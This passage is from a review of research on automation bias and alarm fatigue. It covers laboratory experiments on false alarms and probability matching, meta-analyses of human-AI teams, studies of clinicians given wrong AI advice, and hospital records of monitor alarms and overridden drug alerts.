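Students also did worse using the cue and the image together than they would have done by following the cue alone. The weaker cues had a sensitivity of 1.93 and the stronger ones 3.03, but students using them reached 1.46 and 2.39 in the final block. With the weaker cues, students barely improved on the 1.41 they had reached without a cue in the previous block. A student who ignored the image and followed the color would have been right about 81 percent of the time with the weaker cues and 92 percent with the stronger ones.

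Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms make people doubt a system's silence by lowering trust in the whole system, because false alarms are conspicuous and annoying whereas misses can go unnoticed. Wiczorek and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the students in their study saw a cue on every trial and learned the right answer each time. The researchers suggested instead that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to stay passive.

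### Crying wolf and probability matching

Laboratory researchers call alarm fatigue caused by false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured it in 138 students doing a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10 percent responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

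Matching is usually less accurate than always choosing the more likely answer. Suppose that 75 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A person who responds to all 100 is right 75 times. A person who matches responds to 75 chosen at random. They respond correctly to about 56 true alarms (75 percent of 75) and correctly ignore about 6 false ones (25 percent of 25), so they are right about 62 times. In general, if a share *p* of alarms is true, matching is right *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. The two strategies are equally accurate only when *p* is 0, 50 or 100 percent.

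Matching can be even worse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the earlier example, where 9 percent of warnings were true and a miss was 20 times as bad as a needless response, responding to a random 9 percent of warnings would do nearly twice as much harm as responding to all of them.

A response rate alone does not prove that someone is matching in this wasteful way, because a person who could tell true alarms from false ones perfectly would also respond to exactly 75 percent of all alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ruled out this possibility by giving people no other information about whether an alarm was true. Their 56 participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant, which took mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught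 80 percent of faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of true alarms from 10 to 90 percent by changing how many containers were faulty.

All-or-none responding was much more common here than in the 1995 experiment. Of the 21 people whose alarms were true at least 70 percent of the time, 16 responded to almost all of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. Even those who responded to some alarms often responded to more than matching would predict. When 10 percent of alarms were true, for example, they responded to 20 percent.

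The people who ignored almost every alarm acted sensibly under the rules of the experiment. Missing a fault lost them two points, the same as responding to a false alarm, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false earned more points and left more time for the arithmetic. The same behavior would be dangerous in a plant where missing a fault would do far more harm than responding needlessly.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check the alarms. In a second experiment, 80 participants could inspect a container's heat image, which took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, no participant ignored nearly all of them. People checked most of them and handled 98 percent correctly. When 70 percent of alarms were true, people more often complied without checking and handled only 82 percent correctly. Checking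 took time from the other task, completing chemical orders. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, participants completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and still only 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. In a fourth, the researchers added another task and found that a heavier workload did affect how much checking reduced the cry-wolf effect. This fits the results of Wickens and colleagues, whose student pilots missed failures after false alarms mainly when they were busy.

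Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, people almost always trusted a green light that was right at least 86 percent of the time, even when nine in ten alarms were false. One possible reason for the different result is that these participants had seen a table of the system's exact hits, misses and false alarms, which may have helped them judge its alarms and green lights separately.

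People can also respond too much to warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students in a simulated production task warnings of varying quality, some of them worthless. The students partly adjusted to the quality but kept responding to the worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. These were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the students were judging.

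### Biased and random advice

AI advice can also be biased toward a particular diagnosis. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the United Kingdom, few with medical expertise, to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Each person worked through 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue cases, which made it diagnose dengue too often. The researchers chose the cases so that both AIs were right exactly half the time.

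When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 55 percent of the time with the balanced AI and 12 percent with the AI biased toward dengue. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58 percent of the time with the balanced AI and 75 percent with the biased one. They resisted the biased AI's errors more often because they rejected most of its advice, overriding 88 percent of its helpful corrections and 75 percent of its harmful ones. This is worse than overriding at random.

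Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so participants who took the base rate seriously had reason to doubt an AI that kept diagnosing it. Yet the same participants absorbed some of the biased AI's bias even while rejecting most of its advice. After they saw its advice, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold were about twice what the change under the balanced AI would predict. Over the session, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the AI's advice, whereas with the balanced AI they chose dengue less often as the session went on.

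*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to random advice. Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible.

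| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and online participants reversed 65 percent of their answers even when the disagreement appeared in a text box and came from a machine without a human form.

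These participants had little information for deciding whether to defer to the robot. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, never learned who was right, and in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that rating had been correct, deferring would usually have been the better choice. Their only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. When two sources choose between two options, make independent errors and are both better than chance, they disagree less than half the time. This robot disagreed exactly half the time, but 12 trials are too few to conclude with confidence that at least one of those conditions failed.

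Students studied by Wiczorek and colleagues gave too little weight to cues that were right up to 92 percent of the time, while participants studied by Holbrook and colleagues gave far too much weight to a robot's random answers. A general bias for or against machines cannot explain both results. People's confidence in their own answers probably explains part of the difference. When the robot disagreed with participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, those who kept their answer had started out about 66 percent confident, and those who changed it about 49 percent.

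### People with AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper expresses 370 comparisons as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

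On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second result looks slightly worse than it is because each comparison uses the higher of the two solo scores, and when those scores are close, the higher one is often partly luck.

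The most important factor was who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's own level (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments in which the AI was always right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
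|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when the AI is wrong. This is a hypothesis, because the analysis behind it compares different experiments and nobody assigned skill at random, but it fits the break-even rule for overrides.

The average effect of combining people with AI was negative in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and positive in tasks where they created something, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19). However, the positive result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, so the analysis is mostly about people accepting or rejecting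 advice.

A later analysis found the same pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though the gap shrank to −0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

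*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The researchers re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 papers included feedback. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

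Feedback alone does not ensure that people use an aid well. In a study by Wiczorek and colleagues, students were told the right answer after each of 200 trials with cues and still did worse than the cue alone. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, students also received feedback after every trial and still overrode an aid that never made a mistake.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers another reason for such overrides. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they feel they haven't if they agree with the system every time. This could explain why people override even a system they know to be accurate, though none of the experiments above tested it directly.

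Adding a person can also improve performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better than the 71 percent the model got right alone. The paper attributes such gains to skill in drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors, rather than to passively adopting them. But as models improve, AI will do better than people at more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found that adding a person lowered performance on tasks of that kind.

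### From the laboratory to the workplace

Because the experimenters set the error rates and assigned people at random, these experiments can show what causes a change in behavior. When students who heard many false alarms responded more slowly than students who heard none, the false alarms were the likely reason. The cause of slow responses is harder to identify in a hospital, where a ward with more false alarms may also have sicker patients and fewer nurses.

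The hazards in these experiments were far more common than most real ones. Half of Dixon and colleagues' trials contained a failure, and even in Manzey and colleagues' condition with the fewest faults, about 1 container in 20 was faulty. If a hazard were present in 1 case in 1,000, participants doing 30-second trials would meet it about once every eight hours. People who meet a hazard that rarely may stop expecting it, and an hour-long experiment cannot show this.

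Most participants were students or people recruited online, and even the pilots were still in training. An experienced operator may know which sensor sticks in cold weather and so have good reason to reject its alarms. In Wiczorek and colleagues' task, no participant could have had that kind of knowledge. Experience could also make people worse at judging alarms, if years of harmless false alarms have taught them to stop checking.

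Nobody was hurt when a participant in these experiments chose wrongly, and a miss often had no worse consequences than a false alarm. People who face an injured patient or a lawsuit might check more, or might follow the system because doing so is easier to defend. The error rates were also unusual, since few hospitals would knowingly buy a diagnostic AI that was wrong half the time. The share of advice that participants rejected is therefore a poor estimate of what people would reject at work.

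## Professionals given wrong advice in simulated work

Researchers have given doctors, nurses and other professionals realistic cases with advice that is sometimes wrong, to test whether their knowledge and experience help them resist bad advice better than students in a laboratory do. Expertise offers some protection, but many professionals followed advice that contradicted the evidence in front of them, and some specialists rejected advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

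### Mammograms and brain scans

In an influential 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. Of the 40 suggestions in the main series, 12 were wrong.

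| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions correctly. Such a drop implies that the suggestions influenced readers, unless those 12 images happened to be much harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that they raise a hypothesis about practice without establishing it.

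Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without an AI's marks. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one person's habits could account for much of the difference between groups.

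### Nurses monitoring patients remotely

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran a much larger experiment, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results mostly concern people entering the profession. Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. A display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the participant rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They did this under four conditions:

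- with no help from AI
- with an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the estimate and the annotations

Participants did well when they rated their concern high for emergency patients and low for the others. The researchers reported the AI's effect as a percentage change from how well participants told the two groups apart without it. Suppose participants working alone give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss closes it, and a 110 percent loss reverses it, so that participants rate the other patients 0.3 points higher than the emergency patients.

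With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96 to 120 percent worse, meaning their ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases or even tended to reverse the two. They could have judged many of these patients correctly on their own, since the algorithm performed poorly on cases that nurses handled easily without it.

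The annotations made little difference when participants also had the prediction, and on their own their effect was similar to the prediction's but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this surprised the researchers. The prediction, shown as a solid red bar, influenced participants more than anything else on the display, even when the annotated data did not support it.

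The study's follow-up analyses suggest that participants followed wrong predictions because they did not reliably notice the errors, not because they wanted to save effort. This differs from the effort-cost model described earlier, in which people knowingly accept worse advice because working the case out takes time. A larger reward for accuracy would do little to help a nurse who sees no reason to doubt the prediction.

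The AI could still raise average performance. At the midpoint of each range, a very accurate prediction improves performance by 60 percent and a very misleading one reduces it by 108 percent. If every prediction were one of these two kinds, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 36 percent were misleading. Morey and his colleagues object to relying on the average at all, because many small gains can hide a rare and severe failure. A hospital would want to know how often nurses using the AI overlook a deteriorating patient they would have noticed without it.

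### Physicians who saw their patients' results

Participants in the nursing experiment had to judge each prediction from the patient's data alone. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians also saw what happened to each patient, so they could discover that the AI was wrong.

The physicians imagined treating a rare, fictional disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0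 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well in both groups (105 physicians) | Drug has no effect (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

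Following the labels harmed patients in the first experiment. The average physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so withholding it from that many patients would lead to six or seven fewer recoveries.

It also made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 14 of the others, simply because fewer of the others received the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of 70 percent.

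Even that comparison was noisy. With roughly 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by at least 14 points about a third of the time. So physicians who began the first experiment with strong confidence in the labels saw only moderate evidence against them.

The mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment because the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would recover anyway. Physicians still rated the drug close to "moderately effective" for that group. Those who had given it more often tended to rate it higher. Vinas and colleagues connect this pattern with *causal illusion*, in which people come to believe a treatment works because treatment and recovery are both common.

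In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was clearly affected how often they gave the drug. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern among anonymous internet users, so being a physician seems not to have helped, though medical knowledge was of little use with an invented disease. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable. Physicians learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only for strong reasons, and nobody had told these participants whether the AI was validated or experimental.

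### Separating the AI's errors from the person's own

When a professional and an AI give the same wrong answer, the professional may have copied the AI or made the same mistake independently. One way to tell is to record the professional's own answer before they see the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

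These estimates matter because a laboratory needs enough tumor DNA for a genetic test to work. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25 percent tumor cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert moved the estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error 29 times and changed a correct estimate to a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 percent of the 560 estimates.

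By that measure, the changes did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Both happened because the AI moved many estimates closer to the truth but moved some borderline ones to the wrong side of the threshold.

The 7 percent figure is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is lower than the share of wrong advice that misled an initially correct expert. Some of the 38 reversals may also not have been caused by the AI, since an expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, so there is no measure of how often this happens.

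In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, which served as the comparison group, the assistant ran in the background, where the physician could not see it.

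The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57 percent). Not all of these matches can be counted as copying. In the comparison group, where the suggestion was hidden from physicians, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and physicians made the same error independently in 19 of them (40 percent). After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching errors by 17 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3 to 37). The increase could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect.

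The assistant helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the assistant. The unassisted physicians could not look anything up, so the assistant's advantage might be smaller in a clinic. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

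### Specialists who rejected good advice

Dermatologists have shown the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They first rated each image without help, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 percent accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

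When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10 percent of the time. They kept the right answer 86 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The 86 percent is not evidence of good judgment, because they resisted almost all advice that contradicted them, and resisted right advice at least as often as wrong advice. In cases where only one of the two was right, it was the AI 71 percent of the time.

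The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65 percent. It would have been 79 percent if they had adopted the AI's answer on every image. However, part of this apparent resistance may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who took the advice seriously and moved from a confident "benign" to the middle of the scale was still grouped with those who rejected it.

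Other specialists have rejected correct AI advice, though less often. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer 54 percent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested examiners on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis.

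A randomized study of internal medicine faculty suggests that this resistance does not come from a general dislike of machines. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This does not show that they judged the advice well, because they could have been equally uncritical of both sources.

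### Why some professionals defer and others resist

One possible explanation is that the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment and the physicians treating the invented disease saw the AI's output first. People who have already answered can compare the advice with their own judgment, and may also want to defend their answer.

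However, some professionals still followed the AI after committing to their own answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's recommendation. When the two differed, they accepted the AI's answer 79 percent of the time, and 96 percent of those accepted answers were right. Across 1,300 assessments, they changed 384 wrong diagnoses to correct ones after seeing the advice, and 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. General practitioners in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) also judged skin lesions before and after receiving AI advice. When that advice was wrong, their share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by almost 6.

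The general practitioners and the dermatologists did similar work in the same order, but the dermatologists had specialist training. Knowing the task well seems to make people more willing to trust their own answer over the advice. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathology experts with more years of experience gave less weight to the AI.

Giving advice less weight is useful only if a person can tell which advice to reject. In the ear study, professors rejected 34 percent of the recommendations that contradicted them, senior residents 16 percent and junior residents 20 percent. After rejecting a recommendation, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. These results suggest that professors and senior residents were better than junior residents at choosing what to reject, but even they were wrong in most of these cases.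 By the break-even rule, professors would have done better to accept the AI's answer in all 26 cases if it was right in at least 12 of the 15 where they were wrong.

In the simulated consultations, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Advice can do little to help physicians who already get nearly every easy case right, but it can still mislead them. The nursing experiment fits this explanation, since misleading predictions caused harm in cases that participants handled well alone.

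The difference between easy and hard cases in the consultations is probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one in which the unassisted physicians did badly. Some of those physicians will have done badly by chance, so the assisted group would appear to do better on hard cases even if the assistant had no effect. The researchers therefore treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

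Professionals also need a practical way to check the advice. An aneurysm reader can look at the vessel the AI has marked and decide whether the bulge is real. A BI-RADS grade summarizes a whole image and gives the radiologist no particular spot to inspect. This might explain why false marks did not sway the very experienced aneurysm readers, while wrong grades misled very experienced radiologists. Checking was even harder for the physicians treating the invented disease, who had to keep track of four recovery rates over 60 patients. In the student experiments on false alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could verify an alarm with a quick look.

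Time pressure makes checking harder. Under the ten-second limit, the pathology experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 in their final answer, compared with 0.41 without the limit. The experts overturned correct judgments in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points with the limit. Countdown clocks are an imperfect stand-in for clinical pressure, which usually comes from a long list of waiting cases.

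None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. The ear clinicians and the dermatologists differed in specialty, in the quality of the AI they used and in how much room they had to improve. An experiment could separate the effect of order from that of difficulty by randomly assigning the same professionals to see the advice before or after answering, with easy and hard cases in both groups.

### Planted errors and real ones

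Like the student experiments, many of these studies included far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with wrong AI recommendations in 11 of them. Participants rejected 16 percent of the right recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones before learning which they were.

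These participants handled about 66 percent of recommendations correctly. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct only 48 percent of the time, so their overrides were clearly worthwhile. By the break-even rule, however, the same behavior would be harmful with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, because it would lower accuracy to 82 percent.

People would probably behave differently with a more accurate system. Participants in this experiment learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they were constantly reminded of its errors. A nurse who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations has less reason to examine the next one. If the nurse accepts half of the wrong advice from a system that errs in 1 case in 100, the nurse follows wrong advice in 1 case in 200. If long success raises that acceptance rate to 90 percent, the nurse follows almost twice as much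 wrong advice from the same system. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often professionals follow wrong advice when it is rare.

Several of the studies used errors the AI actually made. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, used a working detection program that did badly on some images because they came from datasets other than the one it was trained on. The assistant in the simulated consultations also produced its own suggestions. These errors are more realistic than invented ones, but they were still common because the researchers had deliberately chosen varied images and difficult patients. In the consultations where the assistant was shown, its leading suggestion was wrong 36 percent of the time.

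Participants also knew that they were in a study and that, as in the student experiments, a wrong choice would hurt nobody. Most could not order another test, ask a colleague or go back to the patient, as a worried clinician would at work. Hospital staff with those options might catch more of the AI's errors, but only if something first makes them suspicious.

All of these experiments are medical, although research on automation bias began in aviation. AI Frontiers extends the nursing results to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, but its examples, a missed wind hazard and a hidden drop in coolant pressure, are hypothetical. Flight crews and plant operators have other instruments, fixed procedures and colleagues who can contradict them. They may also have much less time than a pathologist examining a slide. So a nurse's response to a misleading red bar is weak evidence of how often a flight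 crew would shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

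## Hospital records of alarms, alerts and overrides

Hospital software logs the warnings it gives and how doctors and nurses respond. These logs contain millions of warnings, and hazards are as rare in them as in everyday care. Unlike experimental data, the logs don't show which warnings were true or which overrides were sensible, so researchers have to work that out from patients' records.

### Heart monitors in intensive care

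*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

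Four nurses with doctorates then checked 12,671 audible alarms of six types, all warning of a dangerous heart rhythm. For each, they examined the heart's electrical signal from seven angles, called leads, along with any blood pressure and oxygen readings. They counted an alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) as true if the pressure in an artery fell to nearly zero at the same moment or the patient's record described a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if a heartbeat was visible in any lead. Pairs of nurses rated 300 of the alarms separately and agreed on 95 percent.

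Overall, 88.8 percent of the alarms were false, but the rate depended on the type:

| Alarm | What it signals | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A run of fast beats that start in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
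| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Beats that start in the lower chambers, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats that start in the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

Heartbeats that start in the lower chambers look wide on the trace, but so does every beat of a patient with a common conduction fault or a certain kind of pacemaker. This similarity frequently caused false alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm. False asystole and pause alarms usually occurred because the monitor failed to detect small heartbeats. In more than 90 percent of these alarms, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one lead, so an algorithm that used all seven leads could have avoided most of them.

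Other alarms came from the monitors' settings. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, and a heart rate of 130 to 135. The hospital's default limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on. Poor electrical contact, which nurses could fix with fresh electrodes, played a small part in the false alarms, only 9 percent of which had a poor signal.

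The 88.8 percent figure covers only the six alarm types that the nurses checked, which made up about 0.5 percent of all alarms. It depends heavily on one patient with faint heartbeats, who produced 5,725 of the 12,671 checked alarms. Even without that patient, at least 79 percent of the checked alarms were false.

A true alarm may also need no treatment. Of the ventricular tachycardia alarms, 168 were true, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the minimum for which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would eliminate 93 percent of these true alarms, but it would sound half a minute late for the life-threatening episodes. Drew and colleagues favor a delay of 10 seconds, which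 would have eliminated 85 percent.

Under the threshold rule, nurses should still check every asystole alarm, because a third were true and looking at the patient takes seconds. Preventing useless alarms from sounding is safer than ignoring them. After the study, the hospital replaced the audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, with a silent message. It expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

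Drew and colleagues did not report how nurses responded, so their data give no override rate. They also checked only alarms that sounded, so they could not count the dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Override rates and appropriate overrides

Drug alerts leave a better record of people's choices, because prescribers often have to respond to them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts on average. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent. A high override rate did not reliably mean that the overrides were inappropriate.

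The software at the Boston primary care practices described earlier also gave alerts about kidney function. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied these alerts over the same three years as the interaction alerts. The software estimated how quickly a patient's kidneys cleared waste from the blood. If the rate was low and the prescribed drug could build up or harm the kidneys, it suggested a different dose or another drug.

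| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses, in one study of intensive care | 93% | 89% |
| Drug interactions, Boston primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney function, Boston primary care | 78% | 29% |

If an "appropriate" override is one where the advice was wrong for that patient, the break-even rule implies that overriding interaction alerts improved accuracy in the sample and overriding kidney alerts lowered it.

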